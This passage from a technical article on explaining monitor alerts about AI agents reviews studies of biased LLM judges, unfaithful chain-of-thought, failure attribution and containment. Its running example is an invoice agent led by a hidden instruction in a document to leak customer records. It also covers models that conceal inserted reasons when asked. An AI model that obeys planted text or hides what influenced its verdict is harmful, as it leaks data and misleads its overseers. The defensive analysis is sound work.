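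The researchers compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. The second adds an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence. It cannot change these notes afterward. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, adds up the scores and cites the notes to justify the result.

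The table shows how often the judges preferred the first summary, from the lowest to the highest of the five models.

| Procedure | No labels | Source labels | Placebo badges | Ties with source labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 46–55% | 75–100% | 23–100% | 0% |
| Listed criteria | 10–21% | 66–92% | 13–88% | 8–22% |
| Evidence fixed first | 3–9% | 4–9% | 4–10% | 83–93% |

With direct verdicts, three of the five models chose the first summary every time when it had the language-model label. The list of criteria helped when there were no labels, but it did little to reduce the labels' effect. Only fixing the evidence kept the results nearly the same in all three conditions. With the evidence fixed, the judges changed their minds in 5 to 22 percent of cases in the Reveal-After condition, compared with 76 to 85 percent for direct verdicts.

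The Flip results are harder to interpret. Swapping the labels should have reversed the preference if the judges were following them, but judges who gave direct verdicts still chose the first summary in 75 to 100 percent of cases. The paper is also inconsistent about which summary the swapped labels favored. The judges may have reacted more to the presence of labels than to their content.

Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. One measure, explanation drift, compares numerical representations of the explanations given with and without labels. It ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for opposites, so unrelated texts should score around 0.5. The reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 are implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict. They may be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure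 the paper also defines. The other measure is the share of explanations closer in meaning to the favored label than to the other label. It was highest for Mistral-7B, at about 0.43, so fewer than half of the explanations leaned toward the favored label in any of the five models.

The study found clearer evidence of rationalization when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With direct verdicts, 30 to 55 percent of explanations used language that matched the cue, for example by praising the padding as detail. The share was 48 to 70 percent with listed criteria and 15 to 26 percent with fixed evidence.

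These results support trying the procedure on a monitor, but they don't show that it would work there. A judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly stable, and so would a monitor that never raised an alert. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. The study also gives no confidence intervals, and its judges are much weaker than current models.

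The procedure also allows the judge to base its verdict directly on the input. The published prompt tells the judge to use only its notes, but the prompt still contains the document and both summaries. An operator could prevent this by splitting the work between two separate calls. The first would quote log entries, a program would confirm that each quotation is in the log, and the second call would receive only the quotations and give the verdict. The verdict could then depend on the log only through evidence that a reviewer can read. The first call could still choose its quotations in a biased way, and it might miss an anomaly visible only across hundreds of ordinary entries.

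### Asking for the reasons afterwards

A reviewer may ask the monitor why it raised a puzzling alert. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well models answer such questions. They used three reasoning models, which write a trace of their thinking before they answer, and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included a particular item in each list, such as Albert Einstein among the scientists.

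The researchers inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, so that the model continued from it as if it were its own thought. Some sentences gave a plausible justification, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item, and counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

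| Model | Item included, no insertion | Item included, extreme / plausible | Reason disclosed, extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The large drop in included items shows that the trace influences the answer. But when asked, the models usually gave other reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B usually disclosed the plausible reason but rarely the extreme one.

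The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. The paper says in one place that the researchers asked the follow-up question when an answer changed, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 cases. If they asked it every time, many of the questions to DeepSeek-R1 wrongly assumed that it had left the item out. Hao and colleagues also call their rates lower bounds because their criterion for disclosure is strict. Neither problem is likely to explain a rate of 1 percent.

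The trace that preceded an alert's verdict is better evidence of a monitor's reasons than an explanation requested later. Operators should store the trace with the alert and label any later explanation as generated after the verdict.

### Whether an omitted cue makes an explanation unfaithful

The best-known earlier result on reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (2026), that study added six types of hint to exam questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Tapwal and colleagues summarize that the models disclosed the hints at low rates, even when the hints clearly influenced their answers.

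*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues against calling such explanations unfaithful. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete but still give real reasons.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80 percent of cases. In a further test of these cases, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and up to 60 percent in some. The reasoning therefore affected some answers even though it omitted the hint.

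Their most direct evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the reasoning from the effect it has around it. Suppose a log includes a note that a senior auditor distrusts the invoice agent. A researcher can combine logs and reasoning from different runs and measure how likely the monitor is to answer "abnormal". With made-up numbers:

| Log | Reasoning | Probability of "abnormal" |
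|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.30 |
| With the note | Written without the note | 0.50 |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.60 |

The note's direct effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The reasoning might never mention the auditor but emphasize the record reads more, which would push the verdict toward "abnormal".

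For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect reliably different from zero in all three small models and on all three datasets. The direct effect was often about as large, so part of the hint's influence usually bypassed the text.

The researchers also generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 with one small model but stayed below 0.5 with the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, more attempts hardly helped the small models. The language model that looked for mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on explanations that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but this doesn't correct the estimates for 16 attempts.

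The hint experiments show that an explanation's failure to mention an influence is no evidence that the influence was absent. They don't show that the stated reasons had no effect, and Zaman and Srivastava show that such reasons can have one. But reasons that affect a verdict don't necessarily give a fair account of it. In the invoice example, the reasoning would help produce the verdict while omitting the auditor's note that had slanted it. A reviewer also receives only one explanation, not 16. If it is incomplete it can mislead, as with the explanations that gave applicants a true reason for a decision but no way to reverse it.

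Their defense also applies only to reasoning that comes before the verdict. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study gave the verdict first, so the label could not have affected their verdicts through their stated reasons.

Whether an outside observer can detect the influence is a separate question. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor correctly classified all 22 selected cases as influenced or not influenced by an authority's opinion. A rule based only on the final answer would have done the same, so this result is weak evidence of whether the reasoning was faithful.

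### Deriving the reasons from outside the monitor

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithful explanations require separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues present CLoVE, an IBM Research method that does this by explaining the language-model judge from the outside.

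CLoVE first has a separate language model propose concepts that could support each possible verdict. It then uses LIME to estimate which words in the input pushed the judge toward each verdict. Finally, another language model checks the concepts against those words and discards any the words don't support. The remaining concepts form an explanation with the structure "because ... despite ...".

In the paper's example, a judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. LIME showed that "cut off" supported this verdict, while "fish" and "cooking" supported the opposite one. The resulting explanation was that the question was harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry. For the invoice agent, a similar explanation might be "abnormal because of bulk record reads and new outside addresses, despite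 a valid invoice task." The "despite" clause is useful to a reviewer because it gives the evidence against the alert.

The paper describes the concepts as verified to be sufficient to flip the outcome, but the published algorithm only uses a language model to check whether the concepts fit LIME's words. It doesn't remove a concept and rerun the judge, which an operator could do by deleting the log entries behind each concept.

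Gajcin and colleagues did not report how faithful CLoVE's individual explanations are. They tested GloVE, which merges many of these explanations into general rules, by comparing the rules' verdicts with those of two safety judges. GELPE, the alternative to GloVE, builds its rules from individual words.

| Judge | Agreement with GloVE's rules | Agreement with GELPE's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 71–98% | 22–71% |
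| LlamaGuard | 57–97% | 61–99% |

The ranges cover seven datasets. GloVE did at least as well as GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but on only two for LlamaGuard. Raw agreement can be misleading when most examples belong to one class. For LlamaGuard on the XSTest dataset, GELPE agreed slightly more often than GloVE (63 percent versus 60 percent) but had a much lower F1 (0.08 versus 0.66).

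Readers had trouble applying the rules. In a study with 18 people, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted the judge's verdict correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who saw GELPE's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would be right about half the time.

### A cue test for invoice agents

A team can run a cue test on its own monitor without access to the model's internals. The cue should be a detail that varies in real logs but has no bearing on whether a session is abnormal. Obvious hints may reveal less about newer models. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude 4 used such hints "substantially less frequently" than its predecessor.

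The name of the agent's language model is a good first detail to vary, given the evidence on self-attribution. The team could take 200 past sessions, including confirmed anomalies and many borderline cases, where a small influence is most likely to change the verdict. It would run the monitor on each session twice, once with the monitor's own model named in the log and once with a different model named. A third run with an irrelevant edit, such as a different file number, would show how often the verdict changes by chance.

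Suppose the harmless edit changes 6 verdicts and the model's name produces these results:

| | Explanation mentions the model | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | 4 | 26 |
| Verdict stays the same | 10 | 160 |

The name changed 30 verdicts, 24 more than the harmless edit did, but the explanations mentioned it in only 4 of those 30 cases. The explanations still matched the name's actual effect in 164 of the 200 sessions (82 percent), because the name usually had no effect and the explanation usually didn't mention it. The correlation between effect and mention is a better summary, and it is only 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

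Code can compare the verdicts, but finding mentions of the model takes more care, as Zaman and Srivastava's unreliable detector showed. The team could first search for the model's name, then use a second language model to find indirect references, and check a sample by hand. With only 30 changed verdicts, a few mistakes would noticeably alter the result.

The simplest repair is to remove the model's name from the logs before the monitor reads them. This works even if the monitor can't be made to report the name's influence. If the monitor needs the cue, as it might need a supplier's name, the team can try fixing the evidence first and then repeat the test. The team should also check that the monitor still catches the confirmed anomalies.

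The cue test checks for influences that the explanation leaves out. To test the reasons the explanation does give, the team can delete the log entries it cites and run the monitor again, much as an operator replaces measurements to test a numerical detector. If the monitor still outputs "abnormal" without the 80 record reads and the three outside addresses, something else in the session was probably enough to trigger the alert.

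## Finding the cause and recommending a remedy

An operator who acted directly on the explanation of the invoice alert might cap the agent at 40 customer records and two outside addresses per session, just enough to have prevented the alert. But the invoice with the hidden instruction would still be in the queue, and the next agent to open it could send out 40 customers' records without anyone noticing.

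Clearing an alert, containing a worker and repairing a fault are different aims, and each has its own test of success:

| Aim | Example for the invoice agent | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the alert | Cap record reads and outside addresses | The detector no longer scores such a session above 10 |
| Contain the worker | Revoke the agent's access | The agent can't read records or send data |
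| Repair the fault | Remove the invoice and stop the agent from obeying text in documents | The agent processes a copy of the invoice and sends nothing out |

Recourse validity, from the section on contrastive explanations, concerns only whether the alert clears. Containment limits the damage but also stops the agent's legitimate work. The agent can return safely to work only after a repair, which requires knowing the cause. If the session was legitimate, the monitor may be at fault, for example because its profile of normal behavior predates one of the agent's tools.

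### What counts as the cause

The root cause is the earliest agent, step or input without which the fault would not have occurred. Research on agents usually looks for a step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as an action whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then

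the action at step t is a decisive error if Z(run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

A run may have several decisive errors, in which case the earliest counts as the cause.

Suppose the invoice agent opened the invoice (step 1), planned to collect customer records (step 2), read 80 of them (step 3), sent them to three addresses (step 4) and entered the invoice in the accounts (step 5). Correcting any of steps 2 to 4 would have prevented the leak, so the decisive error is the earliest of them, step 2. The detector, however, reacted to steps 3 and 4. Shah (2026) writes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it.

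The definition fits this case imperfectly. It covers only agents' actions, so it identifies step 2 but not the text in the invoice, which someone has to remove. It also applies only to failed runs, and this agent entered the invoice correctly. To use it here, an operator would have to define failure as data leaving the company. The benchmarks described below consist mostly of runs that failed their tasks, so their results may not apply to workers that finish a task but also do something improper.

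### Reading the log

Zhang and colleagues built a test set called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 systems in which several agents work together. A program assembled 126 of the systems for particular tasks, and developers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them.

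The researchers then had GPT-4o use three methods to look for the same agents and steps. In the first, it read the whole log and gave one answer. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake until one step remained. The table shows the results when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the task, which an operator usually won't have either.

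| Method | Right agent, assembled systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Repeated halving | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, a task that LumiMAS's root-cause agent also did relatively well. None of the methods was good at naming the step. On the assembled systems' logs, all three methods named the step less accurately than a random choice would, even though these logs had at most ten steps. When GPT-4o also had the correct answer, reading one step at a time identified the right step in 26 percent of these logs. The best step accuracy was 14.2 percent, averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the answer.

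The weakness of reading one step at a time is that a harmless early slip can end the search. This method also used about 88,000 tokens per Magentic-One log, compared with 17,000 for a single reading. Accuracy approached zero for every method on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Identifying a step close to the error can still save a reviewer time. On the Magentic-One logs, the method of reading the whole log identified a step within five steps of the correct one in 43 percent of cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 73 percent by the same standard for a newer method on different runs. A system that intervenes automatically needs more precision, because acting after the error may be too late. The newer method's predictions fell on the critical step or up to three steps before it in 50 percent of cases.

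Diagnoses that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful in aggregate. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most failures in Magentic-One. An operator with hundreds of alerts could learn which component needs work even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, set a broader task, in which a model must list every error in a trace with its location and category. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, some from web research and others from coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of eight models:

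| Traces | Right location | Right location and category |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 55% | 18% |
| Coding | 24% | 5% |

According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), these are shares of the errors the model reported, so they exclude errors it missed. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and the coding traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens, were too long for three of the eight models.

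A complete list of errors may still leave the cause unclear. The traces in TRAIL contain nearly six errors each on average. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow an instruction make up 42 percent of all the errors, and many of these have little impact, so a reviewer would have to work out which errors in a trace mattered.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The best published step accuracy on Who&When has since risen to 52 percent for the assembled systems and 28 percent for Magentic-One, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). For comparison, always naming the first step is right 16 percent of the time on the assembled systems, and always naming the last step is right 12 percent of the time on Magentic-One.

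Results on a larger successor, Who&When Pro, look far better. Its 6,257 failures come from errors that researchers planted in the runs, so the right answers are known. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model on such labeled failures. The model represents each step by its words and fragments of words, and it learns by comparing the step that caused a failure with other steps of the same run. At test time, it picks the step with the highest score. Duan and colleagues also tested it on two sets of natural failures, retraining it on each set's own labels:

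| Test set | Failures | RecordRoute | Best of three untrained language models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 planted | 88.5% | 62.3% | 31.1% |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | 37.5% | 19.8% | 11.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27.1% | 23.9% | 8.7% |

The natural sets are much smaller, so the model had less to learn from, but the untrained language models also did far worse on them, so planted errors may be easier to recognize. When the researchers hid the content words and the task description, accuracy on all the planted failures fell only from 90.9 to 86.8 percent. The model apparently needed little information about what the agent was doing, perhaps because planted errors differ in form from the steps around them.

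RecordRoute also did poorly on unfamiliar software. When Duan and colleagues left one agent framework at a time out of the training data, it found the right step in 49.0 percent of the planted failures. Always choosing the last step would have been right in 49.4 percent. An operator should therefore expect a tool to be less accurate on the operator's own agents than the vendor's published figures. The results on natural failures suggest showing the reviewer several candidate steps, because the right step was among the top three 78 percent of the time on CatchBench.

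Some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and found the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans in one session, and each plan could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

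In many failures, no step made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif studied τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop by changing a database. They looked for the decisive step, meaning the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures contained one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable, and by convention the step where it gave up is labeled decisive. On one set of shop tasks, always naming the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 96 percent of the time. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

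This convention also affects the scores of language models. Mistral-Small-24B found the labeled step in 41 percent of the failures on one set of airline tasks. When the researchers told it that the point of giving up counts as decisive, its accuracy rose to 85 percent. An alert that names a cause should therefore include a definition of "cause", because a step where the agent stopped with the task unfinished needs a different repair from a step where it canceled the wrong booking.

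The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranges from 2 percent on the shop tasks to 87 percent when GPT-4.1 handled telecom support in a newer version of the benchmark. So operators would have to measure this share for their own workers.

Benchmarks also leave out the runs that are hardest to diagnose. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) kept 1,000 of 1,890 research runs that contained errors, and one requirement was that the log itself contain evidence of the error. *CodeTracer* (2026) likewise selected coding runs with sufficient evidence in the trace. In real alerts, the log may lack that evidence. If the invoice agent's log recorded only tool calls, no method could find the hidden instruction by reading the log.

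### Replaying the run with one step corrected

A diagnosis from a log is a hypothesis, which the operator can test by replaying the run. The operator restores the state before the suspected step, corrects that step and lets the agent continue. For the invoice agent, the operator might replace the plan to collect customer records with a plan to enter the invoice, then check whether any records leave the company.

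DoVer, a system developed by Ma and colleagues, automates this for groups of agents. A language model divides the log into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan, and suggests a faulty step in each. The system then rewrites the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent and reruns the task from that point. This turned 18 and 28 percent of failed runs into successes on two sets of tasks with Magentic-One, and 49 percent on math problems with another agent framework. The system could confirm or refute 30 to 60 percent of its hypotheses. A failed rerun refutes a hypothesis only if the agents carried out the correction. DoVer also can't supply an ability that an agent lacks, such as searching within a web page.

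Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each make the same failed run succeed. Likewise, in the invoice session, correcting the plan, blocking the record reads or blocking the outside addresses would prevent the leak. A successful replay therefore shows that a correction works, but not that it addresses the only cause or the best one to repair. For example, correcting the plan in one session would not protect the next session that opens the same invoice.

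Chance can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction in 70 percent of runs. A rerun with no correction would then be clean 30 percent of the time, so one clean rerun proves little. Five clean reruns in a row would happen by chance only 0.2 percent of the time:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

Shah's method reruns the agent many times and measures how changing one step shifts the whole range of outcomes. When steps interact, it can use Shapley values to divide responsibility among them. In a test on an artificial system whose failures depended on two steps together, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about zero, close to the known answer. Shah validated the method on artificial systems with planted causes, so its accuracy on real agents remains to be shown.

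Replay requires saved states and tools that are safe to run again. An investigator can't let the invoice agent email customer records a second time, so the replay needs copies of the data and simulated outside addresses. If the copies differ from the real environment, the agent may behave differently.

### Where remedies come from

The simplest source of remedies is a playbook, a fixed list of responses for each type of alert. Google Cloud publishes one for suspicious activity in AI systems. If data may be leaving the organization, Google recommends revoking the roles of the account named in the alert until the investigation is complete, and adding restrictive policies to the affected data. If an account creates access tokens for other projects, Google recommends checking whether the work requires this and removing the permission if it doesn't.

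Playbooks are quick and easy to audit, but the same type of alert can have different causes. Eighty record reads could come from an attack, a badly worded request or a legitimate audit. Google warns that its recommended steps may not suit every finding and could disrupt operations, and it advises operators to investigate before they act. Google calls the guidance informal and does not guarantee that it works against any threat.

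According to Google Cloud's *View security findings*, operators can use Google's Gemini model to help fix certain problems if they manage the affected resources through Terraform, a tool that describes a cloud setup in text files. For other problems, Google Cloud offers ready-made snippets. It also lists the permissions an agent has but doesn't use, so an operator can remove them with less risk of breaking the agent's work.

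A model trained on past incidents can recommend something more specific. Iyer, Ravi and colleagues (2022) describe such a model for software robots in *System and Computer-Implemented Method for Managing Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Robots*, a patent application by UiPath, which sells them. When a robot fails, a developer usually needs a few hours to read its log and fix the problem. The proposed model learns from earlier problems, their logs and the fixes developers applied. Given the log of a new failure, it outputs a corrective action with a confidence score.

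The application describes a system that can apply the fix automatically or ask a user to approve it when the score is above a threshold. When the score is below the threshold, the system alerts a user. If the problem is new, a developer fixes it, and the fix becomes training data for the next version of the model.

This design suits software robots, which repeatedly fail in similar ways, but a patent application is not evidence that the method works. The confidence score would also need testing against outcomes, for example by checking that about 90 percent of fixes scored 0.9 succeed. Even if the score passed, the model could recommend poor fixes. If developers usually restarted a robot and closed the ticket, the model would learn to recommend restarting, which may only clear the error until the next run. The training data may also be hard to assemble, as Haukilintu found when he tried to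 connect a bank's robot logs with its support tickets.

Another approach retrieves the few past incidents most similar to a new alert when it arrives, and gives their descriptions and fixes to a language model, which writes a recommendation. This approach needs no retraining when new incidents arrive, and a reviewer can read the cases behind the advice. Language models can also collect evidence for the diagnosis. Deshpande and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language-model agents used retrieval tools to gather logs and metrics about failures in cloud systems.

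Retrieval can mislead because similar symptoms can have different causes. The sessions whose four totals are closest to the invoice session's might all come from busy month-ends, and a model given those cases would probably recommend doing nothing. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *DAAF* about agents that share instructions and data. Their system treats two cases as alike only if the requests are compatible and the same changes had similar effects on both.

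DAAF chooses which part of an agent system to change. People prepare replacements in advance for parts such as prompts, pieces of reference knowledge, written procedures and settings. During training, the system applies different combinations of replacements, reruns the tasks and records each replacement's effect. These effects are again Shapley values, but they divide up a change in task success instead of an anomaly score. For a new case, the system predicts the effects without a rerun, then recommends one replacement, recommends no change, or reports that it can't find a suitable repair.

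Only 11 percent of replacements had any effect when applied alone, compared with 31 percent when applied alongside others. Testing replacements one at a time may therefore miss some that work only in combination.

Yuan and colleagues tested DAAF on 114 telecom support tasks, of which the unmodified agent had failed 83.

| Before the recommended change | Number of tasks | Succeeded after it |
|---|---|---|
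| Failed | 83 | 52 |
| Succeeded | 31 | 30 |
| Total | 114 | 82 |

Success rose from 27 to 72 percent, and only one task got worse. This is strong evidence that choosing among prepared repairs works in that environment, but it doesn't show that a system could write the repairs itself. The test also rewards completing the task, so it wouldn't penalize an agent that entered the invoice correctly but leaked customer records.

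Writing new repairs appears to be harder. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of real faults in agent software, each with a test that fails until someone fixes the fault. Coding agents at the time fixed few of these faults.

### Judging a recommended remedy

DoVer and DAAF were both evaluated by carrying out the recommended fix. Two easier methods are to compare a recommendation's wording with what an engineer wrote at the time, or to ask experts to rate it.

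The wording of a remedy can be a poor guide to its effect. "Revoke the agent's access, then restart it" and "Restart the agent, then revoke its access" contain the same actions, but the second gives the agent time to send more data. "Set the invoice aside" and "Remove the document from the queue" share few words but have the same effect.

Experts can recognize both cases and reject a dangerous suggestion before anyone tries it. But they judge whether a remedy sounds right for the cause they believe in. If the alert lists a hallucination as the cause, an expert may rate a sensible remedy for hallucinations highly and never ask about the invoice.

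Carrying out the fix avoids these problems if the test covers the right outcome. For the invoice agent, the test should check that no records leave the company and that the agent still enters the invoice correctly and handles ordinary invoices. A change that passes only the check for leaks might have disabled the agent.

### Matching the action to the confidence

An operator rarely has to wait for a full diagnosis before doing anything. The right amount of confidence depends on what the action costs if it turns out to be unnecessary. If p is the probability that the action is needed, b the benefit when it is, and c the cost when it isn't, acting is worthwhile on average when

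p > c / (b + c)

Suppose pausing the invoice agent costs $50 in delays if the session was legitimate and prevents a $5,000 loss if it wasn't. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 1 percent. If rewriting the instructions of every invoice agent costs $5,000 when the suspected cause is wrong and saves $5,000 when it is right, rewriting them is worthwhile only if the suspected cause is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

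These probabilities are for different claims. Whether to pause depends on how likely it is that the session is harmful, and whether to rewrite the instructions depends on how likely it is that they are at fault.

The probability of harm after an alert can be low because many alerts are false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares an agent's internal activations with those of successful runs. At a threshold that flags 10 percent of successful runs, only 25 percent of its alerts would be correct if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent failed. With the made-up costs above, even a 6 percent chance of harm would justify a pause, but most pauses would interrupt legitimate work.

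The table ranks the main actions roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Action | What undoing it involves | Confidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the worker | Resuming it, with some delay | That the session may be harmful |
| Revoke its credentials | Restoring them and restarting dependent work | That the session may be harmful; the cause can remain unknown |
| Narrow its permissions | Restoring them if legitimate tasks fail | Which permission the fault used |
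| Correct its instructions | Returning to the old version, though other sessions may already have used the new one | That the instructions contributed to the fault, ideally confirmed by replay |
| Roll back its work | Repeating any valid work that the rollback erased | Where the damage began |
| Retrain the model | Returning to the old model, after considerable expense | That the fault recurs and simpler repairs don't work |
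| Delete the agent or its account | Rebuilding it, possibly without its history | That the deletion is safe and the investigation no longer needs it |

The order can vary by case. Pausing an agent halfway through a bank transfer may do more harm than letting it finish and then narrowing its permissions. Rolling back can restore a changed database but can't recall a sent email.

AWS warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because someone could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. Its procedure therefore blocks every request from the agent by attaching a deny-all policy to the agent's role, the cloud identity that holds its permissions. The role remains available to investigators, and workflows that depend on the agent switch to a safe fallback.

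Google's guidance similarly recommends that operators disable a suspicious account first and delete it only when they are confident that deletion is safe. Its procedure for a compromised agent identity is less cautious, since operators remove the identity by deleting the agent's running instance. They should back up the logs first because the instance may hold evidence of the cause.

AWS recommends containing an agent automatically above a set severity, because the agent can do hours of damage before a person responds. But it recommends that more than one person authorize restoring the agent. It also advises testing the whole procedure every quarter.

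The invoice agent's score of 54 is enough to justify automatically saving the agent's state and blocking its access. A reviewer can then read the documents the agent opened, find the hidden instruction and set the invoice aside, which is easy to reverse if the suspicion is wrong. Replays with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction caused the leak. If it did, the operator can limit which addresses the agent may contact, change how it treats text in documents, and run the agent several times on a copy of the invoice before anyone restores its access.

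## How explanations change reviewers' decisions

A reviewer who opens the invoice alert can dismiss it, investigate it or act on it, and the explanation can help or mislead them in each choice. Someone who knows about an audit can dismiss the alert as soon as they read "80 customer records instead of the usual 20", but a reviewer might also dismiss a real leak because the explanation mentions a month-end backlog. During an investigation, the reviewer checks the suspected cause first, so a wrong one can waste hours.

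Acting on an alarm's suspected cause without investigating can be worse than ignoring that cause and escalating the alarm. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated alarms from oilfield sensors, without human participants. Among attacks that triggered an alarm, the system mislabeled 58 percent as equipment faults or environmental effects. Always acting on the most likely cause therefore cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm.

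Reviewers also differ widely from one another. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), security analysts marked alerts as "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info". Three analysts who reviewed the same queue escalated 62, 24 and 17 percent of the alerts. Researchers who gave explanations to a few analysts and withheld them from a few others could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the explanations.

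### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose an office runs 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of them faulty. The monitor catches 90 percent of the faulty sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

real alerts = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

About 109 alerts arrive each day, and only 8 percent of them are real.

A narrator's stated confidence helps reviewers only if it is higher for real alerts than for false ones. If the narrator explains all the alerts with equal confidence, the reviewer reads about 100 convincing accounts of problems that don't exist along with nine of real ones, and each alert still has an 8 percent chance of being real. If the narrator instead sounded confident about 90 percent of the real alerts and only 20 percent of the false ones, the reviewer would get about 28 confident explanations. Eight of those would be for real alerts, so an alert with a confident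 explanation would have a 29 percent chance of being real.

The share of false alerts depends heavily on how common faults are. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for agents that claim success after failing a task. When the detector flagged 10 percent of runs, half of those were false alarms.

The security vendor Abnormal AI surveyed security professionals about unusual behavior for its 2026 State of Behavioral Security Report. Just over half said their organizations typically needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. This figure covers all behavioral anomalies, including those of human users. In four hours, the office in the example would run nearly 1,700 more sessions.

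Nearly half of the respondents said their organizations were not at all effective at building and maintaining profiles of normal agent behavior, while about two in five rated their organizations very or extremely effective. The most common obstacles to using these profiles more widely were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. The vendor behind the survey has an interest in reporting unmet needs, but weak profiles can add many false alerts. If a poor profile raised the false-positive rate from 1 to 2 percent, the office would get about 209 alerts a day, and still only nine would be real.

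### Accepting advice whether or not it is right

Research on AI advice in general gives reason to worry about convincing explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people completed tasks from three datasets with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

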